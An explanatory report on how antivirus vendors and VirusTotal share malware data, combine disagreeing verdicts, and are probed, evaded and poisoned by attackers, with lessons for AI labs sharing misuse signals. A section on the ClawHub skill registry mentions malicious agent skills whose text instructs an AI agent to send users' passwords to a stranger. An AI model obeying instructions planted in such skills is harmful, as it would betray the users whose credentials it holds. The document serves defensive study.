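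Sharing can also be too slow to matter. Jin and colleagues found that about 72% of malicious web addresses appeared in public sources no later than on VirusTotal, but file hashes usually appeared in those sources much later than on VirusTotal. They also looked for the first known samples of Mirai, malware that took over internet-connected devices, and WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. Only two of the ten sources ever listed either sample, taking 43 and 55 days for Mirai and 96 and 109 days for WannaCry. By then every antivirus vendor already knew about WannaCry, at least from the news. Later variants appeared sooner, after 10 to 50 days on average, but Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours.

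*Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a controlled test. The researchers wrote a harmless program that behaves a little like a keylogger and sent a unique copy to each of 30 security vendors and platforms. Whenever somebody ran a copy, it contacted a web domain with an identifying code in its name and created another copy that carried the history of the earlier runs. When a company that the researchers had not sent the program to ran it, they could tell which original recipient it had come from.

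Nobody could have come across these files in the wild, which removes the main ambiguity in the other studies. Twenty of the 30 recipients (67%) had their copy analysed, almost always within 30 minutes, but only 17% passed on what they found. Antivirus companies, with one exception, rarely shared. Four well-connected vendors did most of the redistribution, while most of the others received files or indicators without passing any on. The copy sent to the best-connected platform spread to 37 other groups of sandboxes.

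When vendors did share, they often took hours or days. Galloway and colleagues estimate that these delays made it take up to 20% longer for somebody to block or suspend the program's domains. This implies that slow sharing accounted for at most about a sixth of the total wait. The rest presumably went on analysis and on vendors deciding what to do, which faster sharing would not shorten.

The experiment may understate how widely and quickly vendors share samples. The researchers could detect a transfer only if the recipient ran the program or looked up its domain, so they would have missed a vendor that received the file and only added its hash to a list. They also used public submission pages, which vendors may treat with less urgency than alerts from paying customers. A disarmed keylogger is also not urgent, and vendors might well share fast-spreading ransomware more widely and much sooner.

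## Combining verdicts from engines that disagree and copy

In the accounts clerk's report, 12 engines flag the fake invoice as malicious and 48 don't. Getting a single answer requires a rule for combining these verdicts. The usual rule is to classify a file as malicious if at least a threshold number of engines, *t*, flag it. The invoice counts as malware if *t* is 3 but as harmless if *t* is 20.

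### The arithmetic of thresholds

A low threshold gives high recall, because a few detections are enough. It also adds up the mistakes of every engine. Suppose that 60 engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given harmless file is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

So 60 engines that are each right about 99% of harmless files would, at *t* = 1, mislabel nearly half of those files. Higher thresholds help a great deal. The chance of exactly *k* false flags is

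C(60, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* engines out of 60. This gives 33.2% for exactly one false flag and 9.9% for exactly two. Subtracting both from 45.3% leaves a 2.2% chance of three or more.

That result depends heavily on the engines' errors being independent. Suppose instead that the 60 engines are 20 groups of three, and each group runs a single detector under three brand names. Whenever a detector is wrong, three false flags appear together. The chance of at least three false flags is then the chance that at least one of the 20 detectors is wrong, which is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

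| Threshold | Harmless files mislabelled, 60 independent engines | Harmless files mislabelled, 20 groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

In a batch of 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, *t* = 3 would produce about 220 false positives with independent engines and about 1,800 with the groups. Even if the rule caught all 100 malicious files, its precision would be about 31% in the first case and 5% in the second.

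The groups become much less of a problem at *t* = 4, because two separate detectors then have to be wrong about the same file. But real groups vary in size, and outsiders often don't know which engines belong to them. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of four because requiring more engines makes a malware label more trustworthy but misses significantly more malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues also used four detections as the threshold for calling a file malicious.

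*Maat* (2020) points out that VirusTotal often changes which scanners it runs, so a fixed threshold doesn't keep the same meaning for long and researchers have to keep checking which one works best. The related paper *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) nevertheless concludes that simple thresholds can label apps accurately.

### A year of daily scans

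Researchers who use VirusTotal to label their data have mostly chosen thresholds by habit. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018. Of the 93 that explained how they combined verdicts, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those set it at one detection. Two papers required 40. Ten relied on a hand-picked set of reputable engines, but the sets differed. Only two of the five engines in one paper's set were also in another's. In 104 of the 115 papers, the researchers checked each file's verdicts only once.

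To find out how much these choices matter, the team took 14,423 Windows program files that VirusTotal first received on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day, and the rest were flagged by none. The team had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until 30 September 2019 and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. In about 68% of these changes, an engine was either switching its verdict for a day or switching it back. Two thirds of all changes followed an update to the engine. Another 3% probably happened because VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine and doesn't always update them together. Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation for 15% of cases, in which the same version of an engine, with the same update date, gave two different verdicts on the same file.

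Waiting didn't help much, because all 65 engines kept the same verdict from day 50 to the end of the study for only 9% of files. Kaspersky and Symantec, the two engines that previous papers most often called reputable, settled much faster than most.

Thresholds hid most of this instability. At *t* = 1, the overall label changed at some point for 41.6% of files. The figure was 3.1% at *t* = 2 and stayed below 10% for thresholds up to 31, then rose to 30% at *t* = 40 and 45% at *t* = 50. If 25 engines flag a file, one engine changing its verdict can't change the label at a threshold of five, but it can at a threshold of 25. A single snapshot is therefore usually good enough with a moderate threshold, but not with a threshold of one, the most common choice in the surveyed papers.

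A stable label can still be wrong. To measure accuracy, the team needed new files that it knew to be malicious or harmless without relying on any engine, so it made 356. It made 120 malicious files by obfuscating four known ransomware programs, which means rewriting their code to be hard to read without changing what it does. It made 80 harmless files by obfuscating a sorting program and a text editor. The other 156 were ordinary harmless programs, most of them built from open-source code.

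The engines made almost no mistakes on the ordinary programs, and any threshold from 2 to 15 worked well. But about three quarters of the engines flagged some of the obfuscated harmless files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. With these files included, the team could get precision above 95% only by requiring 45 to 55 detections, and even the best of those thresholds missed about half of the malware.

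This is probably because many engines treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware, although legitimate companies also use it to protect their code from copying. Engines can therefore make the same mistake without sharing code or copying each other. Five engines with good reputations (AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec) detected most of the malware but also flagged most of the obfuscated harmless files, whereas Kaspersky and two lesser-known engines, Jiangmin and Zillya, told them apart fairly well. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) also found that some high-reputation engines reverse their verdicts when a program is obfuscated.

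These accuracy figures are rough because all the malware came from four ransomware programs and all the obfuscated harmless files came from two programs, so the 200 obfuscated files are much less varied than 200 unrelated files would be. The finding that engines share a weakness is more reliable than the exact thresholds. Misuse classifiers at different AI labs could also share a weakness. If they all treated requests for exploit code as attacks, several labs would flag the same legitimate security researcher, and their agreement would be very weak evidence of misuse.

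### Engines that move together

The same daily scans showed which engines are nearly duplicates. Zhu and colleagues divided each engine's verdicts on a file into weeks and recorded how often the verdict changed each week and how long the engine kept the same one. Two engines that changed their verdicts in the same week therefore scored as more similar than two that made the same change months apart.

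At the strictest useful setting, 16 of the 65 engines fell into five groups. The largest was GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, any two of these six gave nearly identical verdicts on 98% of the files. Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products formed another. Some of this agreement is easy, since half the files were not flagged by any engine on the first day. But the other 49 engines scanned the same files and formed no groups at that setting.

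Some of the overlap arose because AVG and Avast, which formed a pair, had merged into one company, and because ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) names licensed engines, common ownership and copying as the three main causes of correlated detections, and adds that there seem to be other causes, which are poorly understood.

Copying is the hardest of the three to prove. Zhu and colleagues counted how often an engine changed its verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure followed many other engines. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites this work as showing that vendors widely copy each other's labels. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious, because two vendors may rely on the same outside blocklist and one may react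 more slowly. In a smaller test on Android apps, the same four engines tended to lead instead of follow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they just copy. The planted files of 2010 are better evidence that some vendors copied, because those files were harmless.

Why engines are correlated matters less to someone combining verdicts than the fact that they are. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating closely correlated engines as "redundant votes" and giving each less weight. ClarAVy, a tool that uses antivirus results to describe malware, counts related products as one vote when they report the same thing. If all six engines in the large group flagged the clerk's invoice, and the other six detections came from unrelated products, the count would fall from 12 to 7.

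The right threshold also depends on what the engines are reporting. By default, ClarAVy accepts a description of a file's behaviour, such as "ransomware", only if five unrelated products agree on it, but it accepts the name of an exploited software flaw from one. According to *MalDICT* (2023), engines name specific flaws much less often, but these reports are much less noisy, so a higher threshold would discard many correct ones.

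Joyce and colleagues also give engines different weights when they decide which family a malicious file belongs to. They adapted a statistical method for combining answers from crowdsourced workers of varying reliability. It estimates how often each engine reports one particular family when the file belongs to another, without needing the correct labels. On two collections of malware, ClarAVy was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the previous leading tool. Because a method like this infers reliability largely from agreement, three copies of one engine could make each other look reliable, which is another reason to merge related engines first.

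### When a vendor's verdict depends on where you ask

The discussion so far assumes that each verdict is its vendor's opinion of the file. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, checked whether this is true for web addresses. They built 36 fake phishing sites, half imitating the login page of PayPal and half that of the IRS, the US tax agency. Each had a new domain name of 50 random characters so that nobody would visit it by accident. The team submitted every site to VirusTotal twice a week. In the second week, they also submitted each site directly to one of 18 vendors that had their own public scanners.

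Only 15 of the 68 vendors on VirusTotal flagged any of the sites in the first two weeks. At least ten flagged the PayPal pages within a week, but none flagged an IRS page until the researchers submitted the IRS pages directly to vendors. PayPal is a far more common target, so vendors may have had more examples to learn from. In that case, a high threshold would be especially likely to miss unusual attacks.

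Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet did best, with 26 sites each, and all three flagged the same 26. The 18 PayPal pages were identical apart from their addresses, and so were the 18 IRS pages, so three independent scanners would be unlikely to miss exactly the same ten sites. The three probably shared a blocklist, directly or through someone else. Malwarebytes, BitDefender and ESET likewise all flagged the same 15. Three detections from either group may therefore amount to only one independent detection.

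For eight of the 18 vendors, the vendor's own scanner recognised a phishing page that its VirusTotal result listed as harmless. Only one of these detections, Netcraft's of a fake IRS page, appeared on VirusTotal after the next scan. Peng and colleagues suggest that some vendors give VirusTotal a cut-down scanner or don't send it their latest blocklists.

VirusTotal was also slow to show verdicts that vendors had already reached. If a vendor flagged a new site during the first scan, VirusTotal didn't collect the result until somebody requested a second scan. A researcher who submitted an address once and looked it up a month later would still have seen no detections.

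For files, the difference between VirusTotal and vendors' own products went the other way. Zhu and colleagues installed 36 vendors' desktop products, disconnected the computers from the internet, and scanned files they knew to be malicious or benign. Most engines caught more malware on VirusTotal than on the desktop, but most were also less precise there. Reconnecting the computers changed the results of 13 products and narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Vendors may accept more false alarms on VirusTotal because a false positive there doesn't delete a customer's file. Both experiments date from 2019, and VirusTotal has changed since. By 2023 it was combining up to 95 scanners, according to *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (2023). Still, a vendor's verdict in a shared scanner can be either weaker or more aggressive than the one its customers get.

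### Scanners that inspect different things

Antivirus engines are all meant to answer the same question about a file, but the three scanners studied in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) inspect different things. ClawHub is a public registry of add-on skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task such as saving meeting notes. A malicious skill might contain ordinary malware or just instruct the agent to send someone's passwords to a stranger.

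The team compared the scanners' results on 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. The first scanner was VirusTotal, with all its engines counted as one. The second searched the code and text for risky patterns. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, relies partly on a language model to judge what a skill's instructions and permissions would let an agent do. The registry also gave each skill an overall verdict and classified 206 as malicious.

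| Scanner | What it looks for | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and suspicious addresses in the bundled files | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Pattern search | Dangerous commands, exposed passwords and similar patterns | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Risky instructions and excessive permissions | 48.7% | 6.8% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of those had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills scanned.

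The scanners disagree less than these figures suggest. All three also agreed in not flagging 47% of the skills. The pattern search flagged only 6.6%, so the three could not have jointly flagged more than that. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the skills and accounted for 91% of those flagged by only one scanner. If each scanner had flagged skills at random at its own rate, all three would have flagged about 170 of the same skills. They actually flagged 468 in common, nearly three times as many.

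VirusTotal and the pattern search flagged similar numbers of skills, but both flagged only 6.5% of the skills that either one flagged. Only 10% of the skills included any code files, so VirusTotal often had little to examine except text. If it doesn't flag a text-only skill, that is almost no evidence that the instructions are safe.

A majority vote would therefore work badly here. The published totals imply that requiring at least two of the three scanners to flag a skill would have caught at most 34 of the 206 malicious skills, while VirusTotal alone flagged 150. The other two scanners would mostly have outvoted it on malware they weren't designed to find.

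A vote threshold reduces errors when detectors judge the same thing independently, because they are then unlikely to make the same mistake. But a scanner that examines code and one that examines permissions can both be right when they disagree. One of the registry's skills saves meeting notes using the login already stored on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but the registry considered it clean because it openly does what its description says. Users can learn from the warning what access they are granting, and that information would be lost if the warning were counted as a vote for "malicious".

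It makes more sense to keep the findings separate and act on each according to what it means. A registry could block a skill that contains known malware, even if only one scanner detects it, and warn users about a skill that needs broad permissions. AI labs would need to make the same distinction. One lab might flag an account for its prompts, and another might flag the same person for a stolen payment card. If the second lab instead found nothing wrong with the card, that wouldn't weaken the evidence from the prompts.

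These results don't establish which scanner was right, because the registry's verdicts were also automated. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of them, and it saw the three scanners' results before deciding. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry called malicious, but that agreement may partly reflect the model's reliance on VirusTotal. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that the registry called suspicious, a milder verdict meaning that a skill needs a closer look, but both systems use language models and may make similar mistakes. These problems affect the comparison with a majority vote but not the overlap figures, which don't depend on the registry's verdicts.

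Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw, propose having people label a subset of the skills, focusing on cases where the scanners disagree. These labels should help show which scanners' flags to trust, but they would reveal less about harmful skills that all three scanners missed.

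## How attackers test against, avoid and poison shared scanners

Anyone, including a malware writer, can upload a file to VirusTotal and read the engines' verdicts. Suppose the attacker uploads the fake invoice and 12 engines flag it. The attacker alters the program and uploads it again, and only 5 flag it. A few versions later, no engine flags it, and the attacker emails that version to the accounts clerk. Submitting altered versions of something to learn what a detector misses is called probing.

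VirusTotal can't easily turn away attackers who use it to test their malware, because a single upload from them looks like anyone else's. But it keeps every version they submit, so some attackers pay for criminal scanning services that promise to keep files private. Others poison the shared data by getting vendors to accept false verdicts.

### Who tests malware on VirusTotal

Huang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, searched for malware authors among 153 million submissions that VirusTotal received in the 102 days to 15 January 2016, focusing on Android apps. VirusTotal was receiving about 1.5 million files a day, too many to download, so the team started with the submission records, which listed the time, country, file name, number of detections and a coded identifier for the submitter.

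A simple classifier scored how suspicious each of the 85,899 submitters of Android files looked. The score rose if nobody had uploaded the same files before, if the file names contained words like "test" or "debug", or if later versions drew fewer detections. It fell if the submitter uploaded many unrelated kinds of file, as a security company might. The classifier flagged 3,078 submitters.

The team then downloaded those submitters' files and looked for signs that the submitter had built them. Timestamps inside an Android app show when its parts were last changed. An upload within a day of the app's creation suggests that its author sent it, because someone who finds a malicious app on a phone is unlikely to upload it that soon. Other signs were a shared signing certificate and versions that looked or behaved alike. This step confirmed 1,625 submitters. The researchers checked 406 of them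 by hand and found that two had been misidentified, including a chat app developer who had been testing different versions.

The remaining 1,623 submitters, about 1.9% of everyone who submitted Android files, came from 83 countries and had uploaded 13,855 samples. When first uploaded, 64% of the samples had no detections from any engine. Analysts at a security company examined 890 of these undetected samples and judged them all malicious, in most cases because they closely resembled known malware.

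Many of these files may have been undetected from the first version, so the 64% doesn't measure how well probing works. The researchers found only 99 series of related files in which detections fell between versions. Some submitters produced more than one series, so at most 6% of the 1,623 visibly reduced their detections. Detections fell to zero in 45 of the series, and 26 of those took only about 20 to 30 minutes, which suggests that the malware authors used automated tools. Only three series began with more than 25 detections, so malware authors were mostly removing the last few detections rather than disguising malware that most engines already recognised.

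Some of these people weren't criminals. A submitter in Singapore who used 13 accounts was a university security tester studying how well antivirus engines handle evasion, and published the results at a conference. A service that banned everyone who uploaded a series of altered files would also ban researchers like this, and software makers who want to know why an engine flags their product.

The true number of malware authors was probably higher than 1,623. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses an author who submits each version under a different identity. They also didn't check the about 82,800 submitters the classifier had passed over at the start. They did check a quarter of the suspicious submitters that their second step had rejected, and found no author among them.

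### The trail that probing leaves

A malware author who tests drafts on VirusTotal hands over each one, often before attacking anyone. But vendors don't automatically benefit. Huang and colleagues rescanned 7,789 undetected samples over about three weeks, and engines began to flag fewer than 500 of them. Analysts had confirmed that 198 of the rescanned samples were malicious, and engines began to flag only two of those. Someone has to search for the drafts, as with any malware that every engine misses.

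The search by submitter did find them. One submitter in Ukraine was developing an app that waits for the victim to open a banking app and then covers it with a fake login page. The samples stood out because the submitter had uploaded them soon after building them, and they shared most of their internal timestamps. By following this submitter and others whose apps used the same code, the team could see fake pages for new banks as the developers added them.

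Graziano, Canali and colleagues had earlier tried something similar on Anubis, a free public sandbox for Windows programs (*Needles in a Haystack*, 2015). They started with 32 million submissions from 2006 to 2013 and removed bulk uploads by companies and researchers, as well as any file already seen on VirusTotal or on Symantec customers' computers. They also removed programs whose code was compressed or encrypted, because they could not have checked the results by hand. About 122,000 files remained.

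The team grouped files that had very similar code and had reached the sandbox within a week of each other. It trained a classifier on 157 groups that an expert had labelled by hand. In tests on those groups, the classifier correctly identified 97.4% of the development cases and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. Across the whole collection, it flagged 3,038 groups. Antivirus engines eventually detected malware in 1,474 of them, or 48%. Many of the rest contained small programs that only collected information about the sandbox, presumably so that later malware could detect it.

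The records can be very detailed. In one group, an author uploaded three versions of a trojan in 15 minutes, each within a minute of compiling it. The first ran until the sandbox's time limit. The second included a new check for the sandbox and shut itself down after five seconds. The third changed only that check. In another case, the malware connected to the computer its author had used to upload it. More than 1,800 other groups contained programs that connected to their submitter's network, which could help police find the author.

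Symantec later found 228 of the flagged files on customers' computers, on average 135 days after someone had submitted them to the Anubis sandbox. Some reached more than 1,000 machines. A vendor that had studied the uploads could have had months of warning. However, the researchers had excluded every file that Symantec had seen before the upload or within a day of it, so the average across all malware would be shorter.

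Government-grade malware also reached the Anubis sandbox early. Graziano and colleagues looked for samples from 12 well-known campaigns of targeted attacks, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Anubis had received at least one sample from every campaign before the public learned of it, but no one had paid attention to any of them. The lead ranged from one month for Stuxnet to 44 months for the spying tool Regin. The malware was already in use when it was submitted, and several of the samples came from American universities that probably collected them automatically, so these early samples don't show that spies were testing their tools on Anubis.

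There is better evidence that skilled groups tested their work on VirusTotal. Graziano and colleagues cite 2014 research by Brandon Dixon, who used the service's records to follow high-profile hacking groups known for targeted attacks. Softpedia reported that Dixon looked for submitters who repeatedly checked files with the same naming pattern or uploaded several files in a short time, and gave each account a score.

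An attacker can avoid some of this scrutiny by opening new accounts. *Towards Large-Scale Hunting for Android Negative-Day Malware* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that therefore ignores who submitted a file. It groups apps by features that malware writers seldom disguise, such as unpacked size and the kinds of permission requested. It then looks for groups in which engines recognised at least one version but missed a recent one.

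The researchers tried the system on 1.3 million new Android files that VirusTotal had received in January 2016. Running on an ordinary desktop computer, it took about an hour to find 10 groups, which contained 48 samples that no engine had flagged. Later scans and manual analysis confirmed that all 48 were malware. On files from May 2018, the system found 15 groups, and the researchers confirmed 80% of them as malware or as less clearly harmful "grayware".

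| Study | Submissions searched | How it connects versions | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graziano and colleagues | 32 million to Anubis, 2006–2013 | Similar code, submitted within a week | 3,038 groups, 48% with recognised malware |
| Huang and colleagues | 153 million to VirusTotal, 2015–2016 | Same submitter | 1,623 submitters, 13,855 samples |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1.3 million new Android files on VirusTotal, January 2016 | Similar apps from any submitter | 10 groups, 48 undetected samples |

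The third search found much less partly because it set a stricter test. The system can flag a group only if an engine recognises at least one version, so it would miss an author whose malware was undetected from the start. Huang and colleagues' search could find such an author, but not one who kept changing identity. Defenders can run both searches on the same records.

How much this trail deters an attacker depends on how likely each upload is to attract attention. If each version has a chance *p* of being noticed, and the versions are independent, then the chance that defenders notice at least one of *n* versions is

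1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For an author who uploads 30 versions, this probability is about 26% if *p* is 1%, roughly the share of confirmed samples that engines caught in the three weeks of rescans. It is 96% if *p* is 10%. Real versions aren't independent, because an analyst who finds one will probably search for the others. Still, storing the uploads is a weak deterrent unless vendors also search them.

### Scanners that promise not to share

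To avoid leaving copies with the vendors, a careful attacker can use a criminal scanner, which police call a counter antivirus service. For a fee, the service runs a customer's file through many ordinary antivirus products and reports which ones detect it. The operator promises that vendors will never see the file.

Scan4you was one of the largest of these services. Ruslans Bondars ran it from Riga, Latvia, from at least 2009 until 2016, and it had thousands of users. One user tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, a malware kit that infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. That developer connected Scan4you to the kit, so Citadel's users could check their malware without visiting the Scan4you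 site.

A U.S. jury convicted Bondars in May 2018, and a judge later sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion. The retailer and Citadel account for less than $1 billion of that, so most of it must come from other malware or a broader way of counting losses.

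Bondars's service, Scan4you, did technically much the same thing as VirusTotal, so prosecutors had to explain why only Scan4you was illegal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service* emphasises that legitimate scanners share data about uploads with the antivirus community and tell their users so, whereas Scan4you let users upload files anonymously and promised that vendors would get nothing.

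Because VirusTotal shares uploaded files with vendors, attackers who test malware there give vendors a chance to study it before its release. Telling users about the sharing lets honest ones decide not to upload a confidential contract, but it also warns attackers. Sharing files secretly might catch more attackers until they found out, but honest users would then have good reason to leave too. Any service that lets outsiders query its detectors, including one for AI labs, has to make the same choice between open and secret sharing.

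Because shared scanners are open, the most careful attackers go where defenders can't watch them. Both Graziano and colleagues and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors can switch to private scanners. By the time of the later study, police had arrested two people in England for building one. The malware authors whom researchers find on public services are therefore probably less careful than average. Many of the programs that connected back to their authors came from ready-made malware kits, which suggests limited skill, although attackers have also used one of those kits against carefully chosen targets.

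Demand for criminal scanners has survived repeated police shutdowns. On 27 May 2025, nine years after Scan4you shut down, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, another of the largest. They took over four web domains and a server in all. CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025) names two related services, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru, which disguised malware so that antivirus products wouldn't recognise it. Criminals could then use AVCheck to test whether the disguise worked.

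Before the seizure, investigators bought services from the sites undercover to confirm what they were for. They also linked email addresses and other data to known ransomware groups, according to court documents described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. The investigation gave Dutch police important evidence about AVCheck's administrators and users. The police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn users, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*.

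A criminal scanner isn't necessarily safer for its customers than a public one. They keep their files from vendors, but they have to trust a criminal with their malware and payments, and a seizure can expose many of them at once. That exposure takes longer than it would on a public scanner, though. Scan4you ran for at least seven years without passing its customers' files to vendors that could have studied them.

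The man whom police suspect of running AVCheck moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure. Dutch police arrested him at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that they also seized his data storage devices, so they may learn more about AVCheck's customers.

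### How one false verdict becomes many

Poisoning means feeding false material into a shared pool so that defenders flag harmless things or trust harmful ones. It works best when vendors copy each other's verdicts, because an attacker then has to fool only one of them.

The planted files that exposed copying in 2010 came from the second of two tests. In the first, in 2009, a German computer magazine created one harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files before a press event in Moscow. It added false detections for 10 of them and uploaded all 20. After ten days, other companies flagged all 10, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file. *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, gives these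 details. Krebs on Security, quoting Reuters, attributes the ten files to the magazine, but it seems to have merged the two tests.

Kaspersky accepted that aggressive heuristics, rather than copying, had probably caused some of these detections. Its article gives no detection counts for the ten files without a false detection, which were a natural comparison. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the rival vendor ESET, pointed out that several of the vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, whereas a vendor that copied everything Kaspersky detected would have flagged all ten. Even so, it is hard to explain how more than 20 scanners could have flagged the magazine's file independently.

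Another Russian vendor, Dr.Web, ran a similar test without planting a detection. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them immediately. A week later, about half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web never had, according to its chief executive, Boris Sharov. An accidental false detection can therefore spread in much the same way as a planted one.

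A small invented example shows how. Suppose 60 vendors share their verdicts and one plants a false detection. Six others copy any detection by a rival, which makes 7. Eight more wait until at least 5 engines flag a file, and another fifteen wait for 10:

1 + 6 + 8 + 15 = 30

Half of the engines now flag a harmless file. Even a very cautious user who requires 20 detections before calling a file malicious would get it wrong. The error can also persist after the first vendor withdraws its detection, because 29 detections remain and each vendor that copied the first still sees enough others to justify its own.

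Kaspersky blamed antivirus tests for much of this copying. Magazines liked cheap tests with hundreds of thousands of files, and the testers couldn't check that every file was malicious, so they often relied on other scanners' detections. If those scanners wrongly flagged a harmless file, a vendor that correctly ignored it would score worse than its rivals for "missing" it, so copying the wrong verdict improved a vendor's results. Kaspersky admitted that it also scanned suspicious files with rivals' products, and that someone could find cases where this had influenced its detections. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* described the problem as industry-wide, including at Kaspersky.

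Copying also has a reasonable defence, since no vendor can examine every new file by hand and a rival's verdict is usually right. Kurt Wismer, commenting on the article at Krebs on Security, argued that real collaboration means dividing up the work, which companies can't do if each has to repeat everyone else's analysis. But a vendor can use a rival's detection to decide which files to examine first without assuming it is correct. Sharov thought a good vendor needed a large internal system for testing suspicious files and checking them against known clean ones, though he added that no company could ever collect all the clean files in the world.

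To reduce mistaken detections, VirusTotal started a project called trusted source, in which large software makers share the files in their catalogues (VirusTotal, 2015). If an engine flags one of these files, VirusTotal notifies the engine's vendor and labels the file when sending it to other vendors, so that they can ignore the mistaken detections and avoid adding their own. This protects large companies' widely used software, but not a small developer's new program, which isn't in any of the catalogues.

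### The sabotage allegations

In 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious accusation from two former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had secretly tried for over a decade to make rivals' products classify important harmless files as malicious. According to the report, which iTnews republished as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of their products deleted or disabled files on customers' computers. The former employees said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals he felt were copying his software.

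They described one method in which engineers added malicious code to a copy of a common program and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals would be right to flag the altered copy, but if their signature was too broad, it would also match the genuine program. Unlike the 2010 test, this wouldn't require a security company to publish a false verdict under its own name, so anyone who could upload a file could try it.

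Kaspersky denied using the technique. Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS" and wrote on his blog that it mixed some facts with a good deal of fiction. The company said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown third party manipulated it into misclassifying files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian email provider Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky, wasn't convinced by the accusation and questioned its timing, since relations between Russia and the United States were deteriorating.

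The accusation rests on anonymous former employees and remains unproven. The damage is also hard to establish, because antivirus products flag harmless files for many reasons and vendors often fix the mistake after it has affected only a few customers. But the two sides largely agree that such an attack is possible, since the former employees say they saw Kaspersky do it to others and Kaspersky says it was itself a target. That possibility matters more to the design of a shared scanner than whether Kaspersky carried out an attack.

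Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* quotes the former employees as linking the choice of Microsoft as a target to the many smaller security companies. If those companies copy a large vendor's detections, a mistake by that vendor would do far more damage than one by a vendor nobody copies.

### Making malware look safe

Attackers more often want the opposite result. VirusTotal lets users comment on a file and vote on whether it is harmful, and these comments and votes are much easier to fake than an engine's verdict. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* (2026) describes a campaign that offered cryptocurrency traders and gamblers software that supposedly traded faster than other people or predicted the results of betting games. When a victim copied a wallet address, the program replaced it with the attacker's, so the victim's next payment went to the attacker.

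Several of the samples on VirusTotal had few detections, and accounts there had voted them harmless and left comments calling them safe. The attacker also used fake approval elsewhere, including stars on the software site GitHub. Victims or curious users had downloaded the files from GitHub just over 5,000 times.

Check Point Research points out that the votes didn't cause the low detection rate. They could still persuade someone who looks the file up that it's safe, or change the verdict of a security product that combines community opinion with other evidence, although Check Point doesn't identify a product that was affected. The danger is greatest for new malware, which few engines may flag. Friendly comments make a lone detection look like a false positive, but they won't persuade many people when 40 engines flag the file.

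## What AI labs could share, and how it differs from a malware sample

VirusTotal can serve dozens of competing vendors because they all want the same thing from it, a copy of the file. AI labs have no single equivalent of that file. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write fake invoices, the lab may have the fraudster's email address and card details, the conversations, and a classifier's score. Another lab could use any of these, but each has different uses and risks.

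### Six kinds of misuse signal

The table compares the main candidates. Its entries are rough judgements based on published cases, not measurements.

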